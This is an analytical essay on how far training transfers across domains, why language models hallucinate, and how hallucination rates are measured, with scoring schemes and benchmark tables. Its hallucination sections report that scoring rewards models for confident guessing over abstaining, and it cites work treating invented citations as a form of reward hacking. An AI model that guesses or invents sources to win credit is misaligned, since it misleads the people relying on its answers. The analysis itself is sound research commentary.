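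More training in one field doesn't consistently improve performance in others. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues limited training to the harder maths problems, a competition maths score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but a score for simple programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found small losses outside maths, which grew as maths training continued. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), by contrast, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-weight model on logic puzzles alone. The share of hard maths problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

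### Do working habits transfer better than knowledge?

Some of the habits an agent needs, such as checking its work, could be useful in any job. Surge AI, which sells training data, has published two encouraging experiments. The earlier one, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), trained a model in a simulated customer support company. The model's success rate on new tasks in that company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside tests of tool use rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

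The later study is a harder test of transfer. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 long tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsing but no software engineering. The model's score rose by 17.5 points on 40 similar tasks held back for testing. It also rose by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software, and by 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work.

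The model's habits also changed. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its software repairs, up from 37.5%, and its average repair added 112 lines of code instead of 416. This fits the case for general training, but the researchers trained the model only once. Part of that training also consisted of imitating Kimi K2.6, another company's model, so some of the better habits may have come from Kimi's own training in software. Even if the results are taken at face value, between a sixth and a third of the gain carried over, so the office tasks couldn't fully replace practice in programming.

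The choice of training environment also matters. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that most agents trained in one simulated environment improved in others. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine raised its score in a simulated online shop by 18.5 points. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the score in the same shop from 28.6 to 10.3.

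### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 between tests of the same kind. Its essay on general capability found that a single dimension accounted for about half of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on ten standard benchmarks.

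These correlations could arise without transfer between domains. If every developer buys more training data for law, code and accounting each year, newer models will score higher in all three even if practice in one never helps another. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, as opposed to a "deep" one in which a single ability drives the scores in every domain. Its data also cover models of very different ages, which raises the correlations because a 2025 model outscores a 2019 model on almost any test.

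A smaller pattern in the data slightly favours the contingent explanation. After Epoch removed the general dimension, the remaining variation mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the others. The Claude models were relatively strong as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models' skill did not carry over fully to other fields. Epoch calls this weak evidence and considers developers' heavy spending on specialised data stronger evidence.

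### Patel's argument from what laboratories buy

In a December 2025 essay, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the improvement in benchmark scores to the billions of dollars that developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts for questions and example answers. Patel bases his argument on this spending. He reasons that if models will soon learn on the job, teaching them Excel and web browsing in advance is pointless, and if they won't, human-like AI is not close. He notes that people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use.

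One reply is that developers need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn better. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would succeed at a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need to know how to make PowerPoint slides, so developers must want models to have such skills for their own sake.

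Another reply is that teaching a model a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but not for knowledge that differs between companies.

The purchases are good evidence that developers don't expect enough transfer from the training they already have. They are weaker evidence about the future. A company that expected models to learn on the job in two years might still buy the data, because it could earn a lot in the meantime by selling a model that handles spreadsheets well, and because its forecast might be wrong.

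### Cheap practice and the case of computer use

Developers often say that models improve fastest where software can check the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel argues that for models to improve quickly, a field must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. He uses this to explain why computer use had improved slowly even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through its checkout.

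XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and an insurance claims portal, partly because real sites change their layout and block bots.

The claim of slow progress has held up less well. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Steel.dev, which compiles published scores, reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% and earned 68.3% of partial credit in a test by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% of partial credit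 on the tasks that work offline, but OpenAI did not publish how many it fully completed.

Steel.dev also lists 41.7% full completion for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading. The benchmark changed between June and August, so small differences between these scores mean little. Agents have still improved quickly within months, but they leave most of the long tasks unfinished in the comparable tests.

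Rapid progress here is consistent with Patel's explanation. He expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could build accurate copies of websites, and developers have bought hundreds of such copies. His harder cases are winning a lawsuit or building a business, where the result takes months and nobody can rerun the same events with one decision changed. Insurance falls between these and web browsing. An insurer can replay the paperwork of an old claim repeatedly, but it can't find out how the customer would have reacted to a different decision.

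*OSWorld 2.0* reports that the remaining failures also include forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived during a task, and guessing when the agent should have asked. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Varied practice might improve these general working habits without data from each office.

### The case for general training

Patel also presents the laboratories' argument that, although models need perhaps a million times as many training examples as people do, a developer pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If a developer bought the $100,000 set of claims cases and 1,000 insurers used the resulting model, each insurer's share would be $100. Premise 3 would then be true of developers but hardly matter to their customers, except for whatever is specific to each insurer.

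Models could pick up those peculiarities within a session if varied practice taught them how to learn. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in its own test set-up, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, so it can evidently work out new rules quickly. But games are among the easiest tasks to practise repeatedly, because they restart instantly and make success obvious, so this ability may not carry over to work where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

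*Connect the Dots* (2026) treated learning from experience as a skill and trained a model in it more directly. The model, which had 8 billion weights, worked through sequences of four related puzzles, and during training its rewards rose on the later puzzles in a sequence. It also improved somewhat in domains missing from its training, though puzzles are very different from claims work.

Longer contexts could then hold months of experience. Suppose a claims handler reads and writes 20,000 words a day. Over six months, or about 125 working days, that comes to 2.5 million words, roughly 3.3 million tokens. Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding one of several similar passages in texts of about half a million to one million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six months of text is therefore only a few times longer than what OpenAI has tested.

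Memory is a greater obstacle. By Patel's figures, Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so the handler's six months would take up about a terabyte. Newer designs can compress this. Video takes far more room, at about a million tokens an hour, so 1,000 hours of screen recordings would be a billion tokens. It is also easier for a model to find a passage in its context than to learn the judgment behind hundreds of decisions.

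AI may also take over building practice environments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, used about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments with software-generated databases and tools. The model gained 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests of tool use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates the environment by predicting how a computer would respond to each action. Training it only to predict command-line responses also improved its predictions for software repair, web search and other tools by 5 to 11.8 points.

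People still do much of the work of creating tasks that need to be realistic. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks proposed by a language model had unrealistic files, shallow sequences of unrelated steps and loopholes in the scoring. The project's own trained staff produced about 90% of the final tasks. Training on an invented claims desk could likewise teach a model to use the software but give it a false picture of what customers send in.

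### Learning on the job

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it works out in one session is lost unless software saves it. Continual learning would update the weights from use, so ordinary work would produce training data. If the insurer's staff corrected 5% of 100,000 claims a year, they would produce 5,000 corrected cases, more than twice the number the insurer would otherwise have to buy.

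Cursor already learns from use in a limited way. According to Patel, its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which edits programmers accept. Tab gets 4,000 times as many examples in a day as the insurer has claims in a year, and every user teaches it the same skill. Patel had not seen a product that learns different things for different users, because current training methods need more data than one customer's sessions provide.

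A model might learn more from each session through on-policy self-distillation. After a week of work, the developer uses two copies of the model, one with the week's record in its context and one without. Training adjusts the weights of the copy without the record until its predictions match the other's. That copy gets a signal for every token it writes, whereas reinforcement learning may give a single reward for a whole task. The method also needs no automatic grader. But if the copy with the record has drawn the wrong lesson from it, the other copy will learn the same mistake.

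More speculatively, the model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, which Patel calls dreaming. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program that could probably beat a human novice after two hours with a new Atari game, because it simulated dozens of games for each step of the real one. A workplace such as an insurance office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

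OpenAI has released a more modest feature in its Codex programming product, where Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search earlier context, though its weights do not change. Notes work well for explicit rules, such as which repair firms an insurer no longer trusts. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill, and compares the method to teaching the saxophone by giving each new beginner the previous one's notes.

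Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up or down, and add what it learned to the shared model. Returns would probably diminish. In his December essay, he suggests that the first thousand copies doing consultants' work would each learn a lot, and the next thousand less. If that is right, common lessons would spread easily, but the model would still have to learn each company's peculiarities from that company's own small supply of data.

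Such a model would be harder to check, because the version that passed the insurer's tests in January would no longer be the one deciding claims in March. It would also keep learning its users' mistakes, because a wrong refusal that no customer challenged would look like a success.

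## Why do language models hallucinate, and can it be stopped entirely?

Broader training and learning on the job would both make models more accurate, but according to premise 4, hallucinations can never be eliminated. Several mathematical results seem to prove this. Each relies on assumptions about what the model has to do, and it applies to an insurer's system that can look up a policy or pass a doubtful claim to staff only if those assumptions are true of that system.

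In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to both stages of training. Pretraining makes a base model produce some false statements even if its training text contains none, and post-training then rewards the model for guessing when its answer is uncertain.

### Judging statements and writing them

Suppose someone gives a model a list of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and asks which are which. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that would do badly on this test must also write false statements. They turn the model into a classifier by looking at the probability it assigns to each statement. If the probability is above a threshold, the classifier labels the statement valid, and otherwise invalid. The two error rates are related as follows:

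err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the chance that a statement the base model writes is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the test statements that the classifier labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |V| is the number of valid statements.
- |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and the threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is a calibration gap. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

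The proof links each kind of classification error to false statements in the model's output. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model has given them too little probability, at most 1/|E| each. In a calibrated model, statements below this threshold make up the same share of the output as of the training text. At most |V| of these statements are true, so true statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of that share is false.

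A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors. The bound allows this because the model's output would look nothing like the training text, which would make δ large. Pretraining tends to reduce δ. If 80% of the training text but only 70% of the model's output lay above the threshold, raising the probability of the statements above it would improve the model's predictions, so training would tend to do that. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model's design or on its writing one word at a time.

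### Facts that appear only once

Models make errors about birthdays because no pattern connects a person's name to a date, so they can't work out a birthday they have never seen. Suppose a fifth of all birthday questions concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. The classifier can only guess on those, so it mislabels half of them, or 10% of the whole test, even if it judges every other birthday correctly. Doubling that gives an error rate of 20%, minus δ and 2/364 (about 0.5%). The fraction is 2/364 because each question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates.

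Nobody can directly count the facts that a text leaves out, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share. If all the mentions of birthdays in the training text were shuffled and read one by one, the last would introduce a new person only if that person appeared nowhere else. If 20% of the mentions are one-offs, the chance of this is 20%, and the next mention from the same source would also have about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. So, as a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

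The model may remember every one of those one-off birthdays, but they matter because they indicate how many others it never saw. The rule also needs a lot of data to give a firm guarantee, because the full theorem subtracts a further (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. Before subtracting δ, a 20% share of one-offs guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million.

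Other errors have different causes. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely get it wrong after enough training. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can remove an error like that, but it can't recover an arbitrary fact that its training text never contained.

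For an insurer or a hospital, the important figure is the share of its questions whose answers rarely or never appear in public text. Thousands of web pages list standard medical codes, but none gives the deductible on a particular customer's policy. The Japanese bar exam results fit this explanation, since models made far more errors about precedents than about statutes, and most precedents are presumably quoted less often. The study did not test the cause, however.

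Adding domain text to pretraining helps with the facts in that text. But a court that publishes judgments every week keeps producing facts that have appeared at most once, so a model that answers from memory will always be out of date. Duplicating every document would leave no facts that appear only once, but the model would learn nothing new, and Turing's estimate would no longer work because it assumes independent examples.

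### Why post-training leaves guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the most popular benchmarks discourage developers from doing this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score and usually raises it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

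Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention might score only three or four because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing a hallucination could score five or six. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a similar problem in training. If the software that scores a model's attempts gives higher scores to long, confident answers than to accurate ones, the model learns to invent details.

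Post-training can also make a model's confidence less informative. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same research, Vempala blames grading that penalizes an abstention as harshly as an error.

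This explanation is plausible, but the paper derives it from how benchmarks score answers rather than from an experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't test them separately. Its own design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model has similarly little knowledge in both cases, but the honest response differs.

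OpenAI's results suggest that developers can reduce hallucination before the benchmarks change. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. OpenAI released the newer model even though it would rank lower on accuracy alone.

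### Penalties that make abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks take points away for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, an abstention zero, and an error would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is:

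c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t, so answering beats abstaining only if c is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, 0.75 means three points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as two), and 0.9 means nine.

The new scoring reverses the order of OpenAI's two models, as these scores per 100 SimpleQA questions show.

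| Scoring | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| One point off per error (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Three points off per error (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 | 0 |

Both models would have scored better under either penalty by not answering any questions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the models were not told about a penalty and might have abstained more often if they had been.

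Kalai and colleagues want graders to tell the model how its answers will be scored, including the penalty for wrong ones. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does can each be best for a different confidence threshold, and developers will argue about which threshold is fair. If the penalty is stated, one model can adjust to every threshold. Some human exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam, already announce a penalty for wrong answers.

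The research was published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on this question. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to its code, four leading models answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about when to abstain, and a language model grades the answers. Because only the instructions change, the experiment can test whether existing models adjust their guessing to a stated rule, but not whether developers would build more cautious models if the main benchmarks used such rules.

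Changing the instructions is also the cheapest remedy for a company that can't retrain a model. *I-CALM* (2026) explores this approach and cites evidence that instructions alone can substantially change how often a model abstains.

A company can set the confidence threshold from its own costs, which the designers of a general benchmark can't do. Suppose each correct automatic decision saves an insurer $20 of staff time and each wrong one costs it $980. Letting the system decide saves money on average only if its chance of being right is above 98%, since 980/(980 + 20) = 0.98. A support desk with the same savings, but errors that cost $20 each, would need only 50%. The same model should therefore abstain far more often for the insurer than for the support desk.

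### Does every model have to make errors?

A separate argument concerns what any computer program can do, however it is trained. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) count a model as hallucinating whenever its answer differs from the one correct answer. They prove that for any list of models a computer can generate, there is a set of questions and correct answers for which every model on the list gives infinitely many wrong answers.

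The proof is a version of Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. If all the answers are numbers, the correct answer to the nth question is defined as one more than the largest answer that the first n models in the list give to it.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onwards, model 3 from the third onwards, and so on down the list. The list can include every stage in the training of every model, so further training cannot prevent these errors. A model also cannot remove all its own errors by checking its work, because the model and its checking procedure together are another program on the list.

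The theorem establishes that such a set of answers exists. It doesn't show that the facts of insurance or medicine form one, since the proof constructs the correct answers so that the models will get some wrong. It also gives no error rate. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models cannot be used to automate safety-critical decisions without aids such as a knowledge base or human control. That may be good advice, but it needs evidence about how often models err on those decisions.

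Some limits in the paper are less contrived. For example, a program can't list every 100-letter string of As and Bs in a reasonable time, because there are 2^100 of them. But people and ordinary software have the same limit.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and all the rest incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in every million times someone asks it a question.

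Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the probability of error as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are, given enough correct training examples drawn from the same mix of questions that people will ask. The method in their proof simply memorises every question and answer it has seen. Long questions add little to the probability of error because they are rare.

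Making hallucinations negligible can take an impractical amount of data. Just 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10^28 different 20-character strings. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show that no method can do much better without assuming something about language or the world. Their result is a good answer to the claim that logic alone makes hallucination a practical problem, but it doesn't show that any real developer can make hallucinations negligible.

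The memorising program returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. The proof counts this blank as an error, but a blank isn't a plausible false statement, so the program never hallucinates in the ordinary sense.

The reply by Suzuki and colleagues is compatible with the bound based on facts that appear only once in the training data. That bound already concerns the probability of error, and it falls as the training data covers more of what people ask, because fewer facts then appear only once.

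### Avoiding falsehood and covering everything true

A model could avoid falsehoods by repeating a few safe sentences, so researchers have asked whether it can avoid them and still be able to produce every true statement. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that a model that learns only from true examples can't do both for most interesting collections of possible truths. Their proof covers any system that writes one token at a time, including one that uses other software.

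Suppose the "true statements" are numbers, and the model is given that they include every even number. They also include either all the odd numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. After many examples, the largest odd number to appear is 99. Producing 101 could be an error, while producing only even numbers is always right but leaves out the odd ones. More examples don't settle the matter, because the absence of larger odd numbers so far never proves that there is a limit.

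Examples of false statements resolve this ambiguity. Marking 101 as wrong shows that there is a limit and roughly where it lies. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for any list of possible truths, a model given both true and false examples can eventually avoid every falsehood and cover every truth. They suggest that feedback in post-training could supply the false examples. An insurer's record of overturned decisions contains such examples, but its policy wordings alone do not.

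Time limits make the conflict worse. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, require a model to produce the more plausible true statements earlier. They prove that in the worst case, a model that eventually stops making errors altogether will produce almost none of the true statements on time, however generous the deadlines are. If the model may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero, it can produce half of the true statements on time, which is the most possible in this set-up, provided the deadlines grow fast enough.

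Errors that keep getting rarer but never stop are very close to what premise 4 describes. However, the model in these proofs must produce a new statement at every step and can never decline.

### Systems that can abstain or look things up

Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could combine a database of fixed questions and answers with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The example refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate, but hardly anyone would call such a system a general language model. Customers want a system that can also handle questions its developers didn't foresee.

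The computability theorem has little bearing on a system that can look things up. Xu and colleagues state that it does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge about the correct answers. They also state that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The bound on one-off facts applies to base models, which hardly any customers use directly. It still explains why a deployed model is likely to be wrong when it answers from memory about a rare fact, and so why the insurer should attach the policy.

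If training rewarded guessing, it still encourages the model to guess when a search finds nothing useful. Searching also doesn't help with errors such as miscounting letters.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves less than its title suggests. Karpowicz treats a model's answer as a contest between its internal parts, and proves that under certain conditions the answer must carry more confidence than those parts justify. An overconfident answer can still be true, and Karpowicz says the result does not prove that every model or every query must fail. He also proves that in some settings, a program can check whether an answer stays within a given body of evidence. The Munich court thought Google could have run a similar check on its summary. Such a check would catch an exclusion that isn't in the insurer's policy, but not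 a mistake in the policy itself.

Premise 4 is therefore well supported for base models, and for systems that must answer every question in a field where facts are rare. None of these theorems proves it for a system that can decline to answer. Such a system lowers its error rate by leaving some work undone. Suppose the insurer's model assigns 99.9% confidence to its decisions on 60,000 claims, 97% on 30,000 and 70% on 10,000, and is right exactly that often. If it decides all 100,000, it makes 3,960 errors. If it decides only the claims that meet the 98% threshold, it makes about 60, and staff have to handle the other 40,000. To be certain of making no errors, it would have to refer every claim to staff.

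The saving also depends on the model identifying which claims are doubtful, and the most accurate agent in the Princeton study was almost no better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. OpenAI argues that recognising one's limits can be easier than answering correctly, since a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori. It is harder for a model that has learned some Māori to judge whether it has learned enough to answer, and a general model is in that position in most of the domains where companies want to use it.

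## How far have hallucination rates fallen?

An insurer needs tests to learn how often current models hallucinate, because mathematical bounds don't give that rate. Test results suggest a large but uneven improvement. The newest models rarely invent references, and some now decline most of the questions they can't answer. Hallucination rates were still high in the latest tests that asked models for details from obscure sources or for answers about the news.

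Published hallucination rates are hard to compare. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, they include about 1%, 65% and 81%. All three can be right because the tests used different questions and divided the errors by different totals.

### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose customers ask the insurer's assistant 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly, gives 10 answers that each contain one false claim, and says "I don't know" to the other 20. Each of the 80 answers contains five claims.

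| Total that the 10 errors are divided by | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 10% |
| The 30 questions it did not answer correctly | 33% |
| The 400 claims in its answers | 2.5% |

The first rate is closest to what customers experience. The second measures how often the model makes something up when it lacks the right answer, and it can be high even for a model that is seldom wrong. The third depends on how much the model writes, since adding five true but obvious claims to every answer would halve it without removing any errors.

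GPT-5's 81% is a rate of the second kind. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports the other two figures, which are both mainly shares of claims. The 1% comes from LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, and the 65% comes from a test that the researchers designed to be much harder.

### What models know without looking anything up

The 81% comes from a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal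 place. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct.

The models have no search tools and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, more than almost any other model, but its hallucination rate of 81% means it answered about 49% wrongly. Claude Opus 4.1 answered only 36% correctly, but it abstained more often and answered about 31% wrongly, so it came first with a score of 4.8.

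Models from three companies led in the six subjects, so the best model overall was not the best choice for every field. The published comparison by subject scales scores to the range of results within each subject, so it can help a buyer choose a model for law but can't show whether that model knows more about law than about medicine.

By late 2026 the best score had risen to 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 earned it by answering 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore still about 57%. Fable answers far more questions correctly than earlier models did, but when it lacks an answer it still guesses more often than not.

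Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a much lower hallucination rate. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 4.2% (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). Voss writes that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but the figure is not a share of all questions. Voss also reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If Carbon got 45% right, it got about 2.3% of all questions wrong. It can't have got more than about 65% right, because its overall score would then have been among the top three on the leaderboard.

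| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 45 to 65 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Partly correct or declined | 9 | 33 to 53 |

Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer costs no more than a right one is worth, as at the support desk in the earlier example. Carbon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer costs more than some threshold between 1.3 and 3.5 times the value of a right one. For the insurer, a wrong answer costs 49 times that value, so more than 98% of definite answers must be right. Only about 95% to 98% of Carbon's are, so even Carbon would be too unreliable for the insurer if it had to answer questions this hard from memory.

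### Is the 4.2% comparable with earlier rates?

In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis listed were 17% and 22%, for two versions of Grok 4.20, and 25%, for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Those rates come from the original benchmark, while Carbon's comes from version 1.1, which the company launched in October. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, after the company removed those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

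Removing easy questions lowers most models' overall scores but has less effect on the hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly, gets 1,200 wrong and declines 1,200. Its score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the company then drops 3,000 of the questions the model answered correctly, the score falls to −20, but the hallucination rate is still 50%. Most of the fall from 17% to 4% is therefore probably a real improvement. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the removed questions must include some that each model got wrong.

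As with the legal research tools, a low hallucination rate can simply mean that a model answers few questions. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from models memorising the published test questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

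### Does web search help?

An insurer would normally let a model look things up, and HalluHard measures how much that helps. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program takes a sample of the claims, finds the source cited for each, reads the full text where it can and checks whether it supports the claim. In programming replies, the program looks for invented software packages, functions and installation commands, and counts the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds any.

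Fan and colleagues tested two models from late 2025 with and without web search. The hallucination rates, in per cent, were:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking alone | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
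| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search clearly helped overall, halving Claude's average rate and cutting GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons (Claude on programming and GPT-5.2 on law), but only by two or three percentage points. Each figure is based on about 600 replies or 1,500 claims, so differences that small often arise by chance.

Even a true claim counts as a hallucination here if the cited source doesn't support it, so these rates don't mean that a third or more of what the models wrote was false. The judge is a language model. It agreed with human reviewers on whether a source supported a claim about 88% of the time, while the two reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

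Search was much better at preventing invented references than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with missing or wrong references fell from 38.6% without search to 7.0% with it. GPT-5.2's share fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but even with search, its sources didn't support 51.6% of its claims. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude's sources supported its claims more often, probably because it cited more encyclopedias while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

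Mistakes can also occur at other stages. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, which describes a February 2026 test with BBC News stories in six languages, notes that a wrong name in the user's question can misdirect the search, and that a model may struggle to extract facts from a document in a language it knows poorly. These problems seem to be small on simple questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with search on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the answer key may be wrong.

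### Rare facts in every field

Fan and colleagues found that a fact's rarity affected models' reliability much more than its field did. Their 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science showed no clear difference between fields. They ran this test because the HalluHard table seems to show that models are much more reliable in law than in medicine. The models often admitted ignorance about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up, but guessed about real ones that were obscure.

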